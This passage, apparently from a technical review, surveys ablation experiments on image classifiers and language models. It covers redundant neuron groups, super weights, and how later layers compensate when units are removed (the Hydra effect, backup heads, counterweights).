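Probes did best on units that were much more or much less active for the class than for others. Removing units that preferred other classes had no effect on recognition of the class. Removing units that were both selective for the class and highly active in general did the most damage. For bookcases, removing one such group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, removing a group from any layer lowered it by no more than 60 places. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing the same kind of group did the most damage, but removing other groups also had an effect.

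Hayne and colleagues concluded that probes are a guide to a network's function only because the units they pick out partly overlap with the units that matter. They suggested that earlier studies found weak relationships because those studies grouped selective units regardless of how active the units were.

The method of ablation may account for part of the mismatch. A unit that prefers other classes is often nearly inactive for the class in question. A probe can use that low activity as evidence, but setting the unit to zero hardly changes it. The same unit may help the network reject images of other classes, but the damage score would not include the loss of that ability because it counts only images of the class itself. Setting a highly active unit to zero changes its activity much more. Replacing each group's activity with its mean, or with activity from other images, would help separate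 a unit's importance from how far its activity is from zero. The experiment also removes a sixteenth of a layer at a time, so it can't show the effect of removing only the unit that a probe ranks first.

### Newer vision models

More recent experiments have mostly removed groups of units chosen for their effect on the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top answer for each of 50,000 images. They used a sparse autoencoder to find *modes*, sets of channels that tend to contribute together, and matched the modes to classes.

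For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. With only the selected channels kept, the network could recognize only the chosen class. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this method required removing fewer channels than one based on activity alone, which supports the view that the most active units are not always the ones a network uses.

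The method was less effective in the vision transformer ViT-B. The transformer may spread its information more widely, but Melander and colleagues point out that they may not have found the best way to apply the method to transformers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports a large effect in vision transformers with a different selection method. Removing the identified circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for removing the same number of random nodes.

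Averages can hide a unit's role even within a class. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) examined a transformer trained to match images with text. It measured each neuron's influence on the output through later attention layers and found it significant for less than 2% of images. A score over the whole test set would mostly reflect images for which the neuron made little difference.

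A test on models that answer questions about images comes closer to removing the most informative units. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the ten neurons that a probe ranked highest in one layer lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points and did not change Qwen2-VL's. Removing 1,000 random neurons, about half of the layer, lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by only 1.0 point. In a third model, LLaVA, removing small sets of neurons did affect accuracy.

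The study attributes the tolerance of PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL to a widely distributed representation. But it also found that bypassing the tested layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, left Qwen2-VL's accuracy intact. A simpler explanation for this model may be that the task doesn't depend on anything the block adds, in which case the block's neurons could be dispensable however they encode information.

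Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked the connections between units instead of the units themselves. They set individual weights to zero in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. Of the 10% of weights whose removal most affected accuracy, at most about 25% were also among the largest 10% of weights, compared with 10% if the two rankings were unrelated. Removing a single weight rarely changes many answers, so noise in the ranking by effect on accuracy probably lowers the overlap.

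### Layer width and the number of classes

Removing one unit can severely reduce a small network's accuracy. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of only 20 and 10 units. The intact network classified 94.6% of test digits correctly. They then removed each unit of the first hidden layer in turn, and the results varied widely.

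| Unit removed | Overall loss | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | More than 80 points lost for most of 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 gained 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | Mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect |

Four of the twenty units, including unit 6, had little effect when removed. Their incoming weights had barely changed during training, so the network had probably never learned to use them. Across 20 other networks, the units whose weights had changed most tended to do the most damage when removed.

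The wider digit network of Morcos and colleagues had the same ten classes but 128 units per layer, and many of its highly selective units could be removed with minimal effect. Width is the most obvious reason for the difference, as reliability theory would suggest, but the two studies also trained their networks and measured damage differently.

Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs. The network still classified more than half of the 6s correctly after either unit 12 or unit 19 was removed, but not after both were. They took this as evidence that the two units redundantly represented the same features. The same result could also occur if the units carried different information. If the correct answer leads by 3 points and each unit contributes 2 points to that lead, removing one unit leaves it ahead by 1, but removing both leaves it behind by 1.

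In VGG-19, a much wider network, they removed a quarter of the filters in each of the two most sensitive layers and retrained the network with the earlier layers held fixed. One pass through the training images brought top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right class among the network's five best guesses) to within 1 point of its original value. After repeated rounds of removal left about 20% of a layer's filters, the gap was less than 4 points. Because the network was retrained, this test resembles a retrained probe more than the original readout.

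Where neurons are in a network can matter as much as how many are removed. In the vision-language model InstructBLIP, a small module called the Q-Former passes information from the image encoder to the language model. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that masking 70 of the Q-Former's 9,216 neurons (0.76%) caused a 30% drop in a score of how well the model's text matched images of dogs. In the image encoder, a similar drop required masking 20,000 of 239,616 neurons (8.35%). Because the percentages also differ, the Q-Former's smaller size alone does not explain the difference.

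The difference in the number of classes exaggerates the contrast between small and large networks. Removing unit 12 lowered the accuracies for the ten digits by a total of about 445 percentage points. Spread over 365 classes, the same total would lower overall accuracy by about 1.2 points, not far above the losses of less than 1 point in AlexNet. This conversion understates the small network's loss, because a layer of 20 units would have to use each one for many more classes if there were 365 to recognize. Losses for the relevant class can be compared directly. Removing the unit that took away most of the accuracy for 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s is still more damaging than removing AlexNet's waterfall channel, but the 50-point loss from removing that channel is not negligible.

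## Language models: removing single neurons and small groups

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a neuron that matters for one kind of token may have no effect on the rest of a text. An average over all predictions can hide such a neuron's role, much as an average over 365 kinds of place can. Language models also have far more neurons to choose from. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that researchers have often used in recent experiments, has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. Most researchers therefore rank the neurons first and then remove many at a time.

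### Curves that level off

In the translation networks of Dalvi and colleagues, removing the 50 top-ranked neurons, only 2.5% of the total, severely damaged translation. Similarly, in recurrent networks trained to predict the next word, predictions got worse much faster when the researchers cumulatively zeroed neurons from the top of their cross-network ranking than from the bottom.

These curves are weak evidence about any one feature. Several of the top-ranked neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, which could affect the translation of every word. For narrower features, Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that held the top quarter of a probe's weight. They found only a couple for the names of months, but several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Removing the month neurons would probably barely change the BLEU score, regardless of the effect on months, because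 few sentences mention one.

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much emotion-related activity remained in Llama-3.2-3B as more neurons were removed. They instructed the model to reply to descriptions of everyday events in one of six emotions, such as anger or fear. For each emotion and layer, they computed a direction by averaging the activity that preceded the replies and subtracting the average over all six emotions. They then ranked each layer's neurons by how far they pushed the residual stream along that direction. Finally, they zeroed the top *k* neurons in all 28 layers at once and added up the activity that remained along the directions.

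This score fell sharply at *k* = 2 and *k* = 4 (56 and 112 neurons in total), then stayed nearly flat up to *k* = 128 (3,584 neurons). Removing random neurons had a negligible effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few neurons dominate the expression of emotion.

However, part of the drop is expected because the ranking selects the neurons that add most to the score. A loss in an early layer also persists in the residual stream, so the sum can count it again in later layers. The plateau doesn't show where the rest of the score comes from, which could be attention heads, activity at earlier tokens, or later components that offset the loss.

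The ablations also measured only this internal score, not whether the replies still sounded angry or afraid. Wang and colleagues did judge the text in the reverse experiment, where they added activity to selected neurons and attention heads without asking for any emotion. The replies expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time. Adding activity to those components is therefore enough to produce emotional text, but the model might also produce it without them. Wang and colleagues note that when Lee and colleagues masked "emotion neurons" in 2025, the changes were inconsistent or trivial, although that study tested how models recognize emotions rather than how they express them.

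### Two hundred neurons for a verb

A stricter test asks both whether a small set of neurons can do a task without the others and whether the others can do it without the set. Arora and colleagues applied it to subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated each neuron's effect on the correct verb's lead over the wrong one, put the neurons with the largest effects in a *circuit*, and set all other neurons to their mean activity. If *m* is the average lead, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

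$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_{\text{circuit only}}-m_{\text{all ablated}}}{m_{\text{intact}}-m_{\text{all ablated}}}$$

A second score, *completeness*, uses the same formula with the circuit ablated and everything else working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect on sentences that had played no part in choosing the circuit. (A neuron counts once for each token position at which the circuit uses it.)

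For this task, a completeness near 0 means that the hundreds of thousands of neurons outside the circuit can't replace it. The scores don't show whether the circuit would still work without its best neuron, because they measure all 200 neurons together.

A case study in the same paper tested a single neuron on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found a layer 23 neuron that promotes the names of capitals, and multiplied its activity by factors from 0 to 2. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 such questions. Since the neuron promotes capitals, the change presumably came at the low factors, and a factor of 0 is an ordinary ablation. Scaling one neuron out of 459,000 can therefore change the model's answer, at least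 when the alternative is a close competitor.

### Searching for groups without choosing a task

Arora and colleagues had to choose the tasks in advance. The largest search without that restriction is by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly work together, and only afterwards asked what each group does. The search has three steps:

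1. For each of ten million prompts, drawn mainly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, estimate every neuron's influence on the model's top prediction and list the five most influential neurons in each layer.
2. Link neurons that appear on the same lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the linked neurons into groups with a standard clustering algorithm, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.

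The influence of a neuron with activity *h* on the top prediction *ŷ* is

$$a=\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\,\right|$$

This approximates how much the log probability would change if the neuron were silenced, and it requires only one forward and one backward pass per prompt instead of a separate ablation for each neuron. Seventeen neurons each appeared on the lists for more than 20% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues called these "always on" and excluded them from the groups.

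They then tested each group on ten million further prompts, using three ablations at the last token. Each ablation covers only a chosen range of the layers that the group spans, and the rest of the network runs as usual. They measured the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the ablation. The last column below gives results for a group of six neurons, described in the next part.

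| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL needed to pass | Median KL, "an" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

The values are presumably in nats. If the intact model is nearly certain of a prediction, a KL of 0.7 would mean that the prediction's probability falls to about 50%, and a KL of 0.2 would mean that it falls to about 82%.

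The layer test guards against cases where the chosen layers contribute nothing to a prediction. In those cases, any group in the layers would look sufficient, because removing the other neurons does no harm. Under the group test, if two separate groups in the same layers could each support the prediction alone, neither would pass, because removing either would leave the prediction intact. The method can therefore find redundancy among the members of a group, but it tends to miss groups that have a complete backup.

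### Six neurons after "an"

One of the groups raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". It has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, counting from 0. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial", with a probability of 0.33.

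Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed its tests on them, to avoid testing it only where it was known to work. These prompts gave the medians in the table. The top prediction had an average probability of 0.57, which changed by 0.42 on average when they removed the group and by only 0.08 when they kept it and zeroed nearly everything else in the six layers. Removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. Removing the group also failed to disrupt the prediction for some prompts, such as "to give you an", which usually continues with "example", so the model evidently has another way to predict common expressions.

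Removing only the six neurons did more damage (4.99) than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers (3.15). Perhaps other neurons in those layers promote words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

To find out how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts that the group had passed. In every test, they kept all the other neurons in the six layers at zero, except for four always-on ones. The table names each neuron by its layer and compares the measured values with a simple additive model.

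| Members of the group still active | Mean KL | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.07 |
| Layers 14 and 5 only | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 | 0.23 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.57 |

The strongest neuron, in layer 14, lowers the KL from 4.56 to 0.68 by itself, which is most of the group's effect. Yet removing any one of the six neurons from the full group, including this one, makes almost no difference. The group loses much of its effect only when two or three of the strongest neurons are removed together.

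This tolerance must come from the other five members, which supply what the missing one would have contributed. More than 86,000 other neurons in the six layers were already at zero, so none of them could take over. The rest of the network couldn't make up for the loss by itself either, since the KL divergence reached 4.56 when all six members were missing.

Shilov and colleagues call the pattern *redundant voting*. The additive model shows how it could arise. Suppose that each neuron adds a fixed number of votes to the log-odds of a vowel-initial word, that these log-odds are −4.5 without any votes, and that zeroing the other neurons adds a constant 0.06 to the KL. With *v* votes in total, the KL is then

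$$D_{KL}=0.06+\ln\left(1+e^{\,4.5-v}\right)$$

In the last column of the table, the layer 14 neuron has 4.6 votes, the layer 5 neuron 4.0, the layer 12 neuron 2.2, and the remaining three 2.5 between them. The six neurons have 13.3 votes in total, and 4.5 are enough for even odds. Removing the strongest neuron leaves 8.7 votes, which still gives vowel-initial words more than 98% of the probability before counting the constant damage. Removing the next two as well leaves 2.5 votes, and the probability of vowel-initial words falls to about 12%.

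The close fit is weak evidence for the model, because the model has six adjustable parameters and was fitted to only eight measured values. But it shows that the pattern can arise without exact copies or any change in the surviving neurons. The votes could all repeat one signal or come from different signals, as with the pairs of units that Meyes and colleagues removed from a digit classifier.

### A group with one critical neuron

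Another group in the same model, seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, fails when it loses one member. The group helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. One prompt mentions malware disguised as "Delta.exe" and later breaks off where the name should appear again. The intact model predicts "Delta" with a probability of almost 1, but without the group it gives "location" a higher probability. When all other neurons in those layers are set to zero, the full group gives a mean KL of 0.05. Removing one layer 23 neuron from the group raises this to 7.37. If the intact model were certain of the name, a KL of 7.37 would mean that the name's probability had fallen below 0.1%.

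| | "An" group | Copying group |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 7 |
| Layers spanned | 2–14 | 23–27 |
| KL with the full group | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| KL after the loss of its most critical neuron | 0.07 | 7.37 |

The two groups are about the same size, both span several layers, and both pass the same three tests, so neither size nor spread across layers predicts whether a group can lose its most critical neuron. Shilov and colleagues expect some groups to be chains in which each neuron performs a different step, and others to reinforce the same direction repeatedly. Removing any essential neuron would break a chain. The critical copying neuron is in its group's first layer, which is consistent with it starting a chain, but it might simply carry most of the group's effect by itself.

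Removing a group can ruin a prediction even when no single member is necessary, as with "an", or because one member is necessary, as with copying. Only ablating subsets of the group distinguishes these cases.

### How much of the model these groups cover

The search found thousands of groups, but they explained the predictions for only 10.3% of prompts. A prompt counted as explained if some group passed all three tests in at least one layer.

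| Requirement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer, up to 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least four layers, up to 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers, up to 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, up to 16 neurons | 6.7% |

"Explained" overstates the result in the first row, since the group may account for the contribution of only one of 32 layers. Some groups also pass by chance, because the method tries many groups and many stretches of layers on each prompt. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons among the groups, keeping every neuron in its own layer and every group at its original size. In a smaller run based on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts and the real ones about 10%, so chance could produce nearly a third of the real groups' coverage.

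In the same run, groups based on neurons' activity rather than their influence on the prediction did no better than the shuffled groups. In language models, as in image classifiers, the most active neurons are therefore a poor guide to which neurons a prediction depends on.

The other 90% of predictions do not necessarily rely on widely distributed codes, because the method can miss small groups. It examines only the last token, so it misses groups whose members act at different token positions. Each clustering assigns a neuron to just one group, which can separate neurons that work together if one of them also belongs to another group. Rare behaviors may not appear in enough prompts to be found, and groups with complete backups tend to fail the necessity test. On the other hand, the "an" rule may be a favorable case because it is frequent and has a clear answer. Shilov and colleagues suggest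 that training reserves small groups for frequent computations that need precise answers, but they did not test this.

Of the groups that a language model later classified, 42% fell under common phrases, 3% under grammar, and less than 4% under retrieval and computation, which include copying and arithmetic. The published subset ablations cover four groups in one model, too few to estimate how often a group depends on a single neuron.

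### One weight that disables a model

Removing a single weight, which is only part of a neuron, can sometimes break a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks and *perplexity* on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

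| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| The "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Without this weight, the model produced gibberish. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. The damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

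A weight, however, is the strength of a single connection, not a unit, and a neuron has thousands of connections. The super weight connects one feed-forward neuron in layer 2 to one position in the residual stream. Setting it to zero cuts that connection but leaves the neuron's activity and other connections unchanged. Zeroing the neuron would silence all its outgoing connections, including this one, so it would presumably do at least comparable damage, which would make the neuron critical too.

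That neuron would still be a poor candidate for the most informative unit. Together with the super weight, it creates an exceptionally large value in the residual stream, and Yu and colleagues found that this value has the same position and size whatever the prompt. A value that never changes has no mutual information with any feature of the input. It acts like a constant that later layers depend on, and restoring it recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Clamping the neuron to its usual activity at that position, instead of to zero, would preserve the constant and might do little harm. The collapse is therefore a failure of fault tolerance, but it doesn't show that the model stores a feature in one place.

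Later tests confirmed the effect in some models and were inconclusive in others. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, some of which have several super weights (OLMo-7B has four). Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in each model. In five other models, they removed weights chosen only for their size, found no measurable effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But Yu and colleagues had located super weights by tracing spikes in activity, and the one in Llama-7B is not the model's largest weight. Choosing by size may therefore have missed critical weights in the five unaffected models.

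The measured damage again depended on the choice of score. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-choice questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still pick the most likely of four fixed answers after damage that ruins its ability to write.

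## Compensation by later parts of the network

Removing a unit from a working network alters the input to every later layer, which may then behave differently. If the output survives, the remaining contributions may already have been large enough, as in the voting model of the "an" group, or later components may have changed their outputs in a way that offsets the loss. Researchers call the second case *self-repair*. It involves no learning, because the weights stay the same. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, treat recovery from damaged input, such as deleted or misspelled words, as a related but separate problem.

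### Direct and total effects

The components of a transformer all add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much each one contributes to a token's *logit*, the score the model gives the token before converting scores to probabilities. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the *direct effect* of an ablation as the change in the output when every other component keeps its original activity, and the *total effect* as the change when later components can change in response.

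Suppose a model completes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in", and three components determine how far the logit of "Paris" is above the next-highest logit. Components B and C are in later layers than component A and receive its output.

| | A | B | C | Lead of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| A ablated, B and C held at their intact outputs | 0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
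| A ablated, B and C free to respond | 0 | +1.2 | −0.1 | +1.1 |

The direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.4. The difference of 1.6 is self-repair, of which B supplies 0.7 by adding more to "Paris" and C supplies 0.9 by subtracting less. A researcher who measured only the total effect would conclude that A hardly matters, although it provides most of the support for the right answer in the intact model. The model gets the answer wrong in the middle row, so the right answer in the last row depends on the responses of B and C. If "Paris" had still led in the middle row, the remaining contributions would have been enough without those responses.

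B and C offset the loss in different ways. C had been canceling part of A's contribution, and it stops when there is less to cancel. It needs no further information about the Eiffel Tower to do this. B can add more to "Paris" only if information about the right city reaches it by a route that bypasses A.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy networks. In both, a first component copies the input *u*, and the output is that copy plus whatever a later component adds. In the first network, the later component adds the negative of the copy, so the output is always zero. They call this *erasure*. In the second, the later component adds nothing when the copy is correct and adds *u* when it is not, so the output is always *u*. Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged in both networks, but only the second network's output carries information about the input.

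### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the direct effect of an ablation was larger than its total effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later components that depend on the missing output. They tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They resampled the output of one whole attention or feed-forward layer at a time and measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

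In the examples the researchers examined closely, one later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. Later feed-forward layers also lowered the top answer's logit less than they had before the ablation. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

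After ablations in early layers, changes in attention accounted for the larger share of the response, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from feed-forward layers erasing less. Much of the repair late in the network therefore resembles component C, which doesn't need a second source of the fact.

An earlier research team suspected that *dropout*, a training method that switches off random units, makes networks better at coping with missing parts. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't explain the compensation here. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training might occasionally break components and so have a similar effect. They also caution that a component may be important even if removing it has a small total effect, and they apply this warning to earlier ablation studies such as that of Morcos and colleagues.

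### Single heads and normalization

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads rather than whole layers, and tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on general text rather than a narrow sample of factual prompts. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair when ablated, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes overcorrected, so that the model predicted the next token better without the head.

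Part of the repair did not come from later heads or neurons at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to the stream's overall size. A head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shrink the stream. The factor then falls to *S*′, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If nothing else changes, the logit changes by

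$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where Δ*DE* is the change in the head's direct contribution. For example, let the logit be 15 and the head's contribution 0.5, and let *S* be 2% larger than *S*′. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% rescaling has made up for more than half of the loss without any component taking over the head's function.

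Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens for which one late head in Pythia-160M made its largest direct contribution. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was resampled, on 99% when it was replaced with the mean, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero. Across models, they estimate that rescaling contributes about 30%, but this figure is rough, and they describe it sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the repair.

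Another part of the compensation came from a few feed-forward neurons that had been erasing the head's contribution. In Llama-7B, the final feed-forward layer has 11,008 neurons, but the single neuron with the largest response made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

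Rushing and Nanda discuss an *iterative inference* hypothesis to explain why models repair themselves. According to this idea, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can do the same job, and the first one to do it leaves less for the others to do. Their main example is the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in sentences like Li and Janson's about Mary and John. A few *name-mover* heads copy the right name to the output, and *backup* heads in later layers copy it if the name movers are missing. When the researchers gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads copied the name too. But some other kinds of head, including those that copy the next token of a repeated sequence, did not seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis can't cover every component.

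### Backups that look irrelevant

A backup that contributes nothing until another component fails is hard to find. Suppose a model gives the right answer if head A or head B supplies the name, and head N does nothing. Removing only B or only N has no effect. Once A is gone, removing B destroys the answer, while removing N still changes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfect backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model.

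Their method therefore measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, before and after the removal of a chosen primary set *S*, and ranks candidates by the growth in that effect. Let *z*₀ be the intact model's logits and *z* with a subscript the logits after removal of the components named. The score of a candidate *u* is

$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal{E}(z_S-z_{S\cup u})-\mathcal{E}(z_0-z_u)$$

Here ℰ is the variance of the logit changes across possible tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over the test inputs. For small changes, it is about twice the KL divergence in nats. A component scores zero if its effect on the logits is the same with and without *S*, however large that effect is.

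Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name circuit in GPT-2 small. In the intact model, the correct name's logit was 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing three name-mover heads reduced this difference only to 2.29, because the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then ranked the 141 remaining heads and calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a known backup head ranks above a head that is not a known backup.

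| Ranking method | AUC for the eight known backups |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removal of the three name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, normalization factors held fixed | 0.983 |
| Growth after removal of other, equally damaging sets of three heads | 0.40 |

The fourth row rules out rescaling as the source of the signal. The last row shows that the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

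The researchers also tested whether the output depended on this response. After removing the name movers, they held the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact network, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The lead fell by a further 0.90. It fell by 0.57 when they held the known backups fixed instead, and by 0.27, with wide variation, when they held random heads fixed. In this circuit, the output survives the removal partly because later heads change their own outputs.

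Evidence from other circuits is weaker. The growth score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, the method completed a circuit for repeated sequences better than random heads did, but it outperformed the next most obvious heads in only five. A researcher must also specify the primary set, and these experiments considered only attention heads as candidates.

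### Fixed counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the primary heads fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that apparent repair comes from influences already active in the intact model, which ablation merely exposes.

Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In each model, a *core* of one or two feed-forward neurons carried much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activity with its activity for the partner statement reduced the model's margin between "true" and "false" by 53% to 57%. In Llama-3-8B, changing a single neuron was enough to produce this effect.

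The researchers then varied the core's activity in steps. If its activity is *a* for the statement and *a*′ for the partner, a *dose* of λ sets it to

$$\frac{a+a'}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

At λ = 1 the core is unchanged, at λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's activity. Every ablation value corresponds to some dose λ. For example, if the core's activity is 4 and the partner's is 1, setting the core to zero is a dose of −1.67, which overshoots the partner's value.

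For each later component *r*, they measured its contribution *E* to the correct verdict. This is the margin lost when *r* takes the activity it would have on the partner statement, with the core dosed in both cases. Their law is

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The term *own* is the component's contribution at the neutral dose. This contribution must come from information that arrives by routes other than the core. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the component. A component with a positive slope is a *relay* because it passes on the core's signal. One with a negative slope is a *counterweight* because it contributes less when the core's signal is stronger.

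A layer 31 neuron in Mistral-7B has an own term of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. The fitted line gives these contributions:

| Dose | Core's activity | Neuron's contribution to the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | −0.79 |
| 0 | Midpoint | −0.39 |
| −1 | As for the partner statement | about 0 |

In the intact model, this neuron pushes the output away from the correct verdict. Moving the core to its midpoint halves that effect. In an ordinary ablation experiment, this change would look like a repair of 0.40, even though the neuron follows the same rule at every dose.

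Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at doses of ±½, depending on the model. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output weights tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so the coupling can be at least partly detected without ablation. In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all of them as counterweights. These seven included five of the circuit's seven backups.

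Ahmad and colleagues show a smooth response that a straight line describes fairly well, but they report that a quadratic, or simple interpolation between neighboring doses, predicted the held-out results better. The response flattens out beyond a dose of −1. They selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general.

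A component would contradict their account if it had almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out such a component elsewhere. Since the weights are fixed, every response to an ablation follows a fixed rule in some sense. The stronger claim is that this rule already affects the output on ordinary inputs. The results of Gong and colleagues partly support this claim, because the eight backups together contributed 0.57 before any removal, and their response grew as more name movers were removed.

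The two studies differ on which heads compensate most. In the dose experiment, the steepest slope (−0.89) belonged to a head known to suppress names, while the steepest slope for any backup head was −0.13. By that measure, reduced suppression compensates more than the backup heads do. Gong and colleagues attribute a larger role to the backups, but they removed three heads instead of altering two, and they measured direct contributions to the logits.

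### Consequences for removing a single unit

Later compensation can't affect a probe on the ablated layer, because the network computes that layer's activity before any later component runs. (Recurrent networks, such as the one with the sentiment neuron, are an exception.) The network's output does reflect how later components respond to the ablation, so a probe may lose more accuracy than the output does.

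Later parts of the network can't restore information that no longer reaches them. If the network still gives the right answers after the unit is removed, information about those answers must reach the output through the layer's other units or around the layer. Relief from erasure and rescaling of the residual stream only change how strongly the remaining information affects the output.

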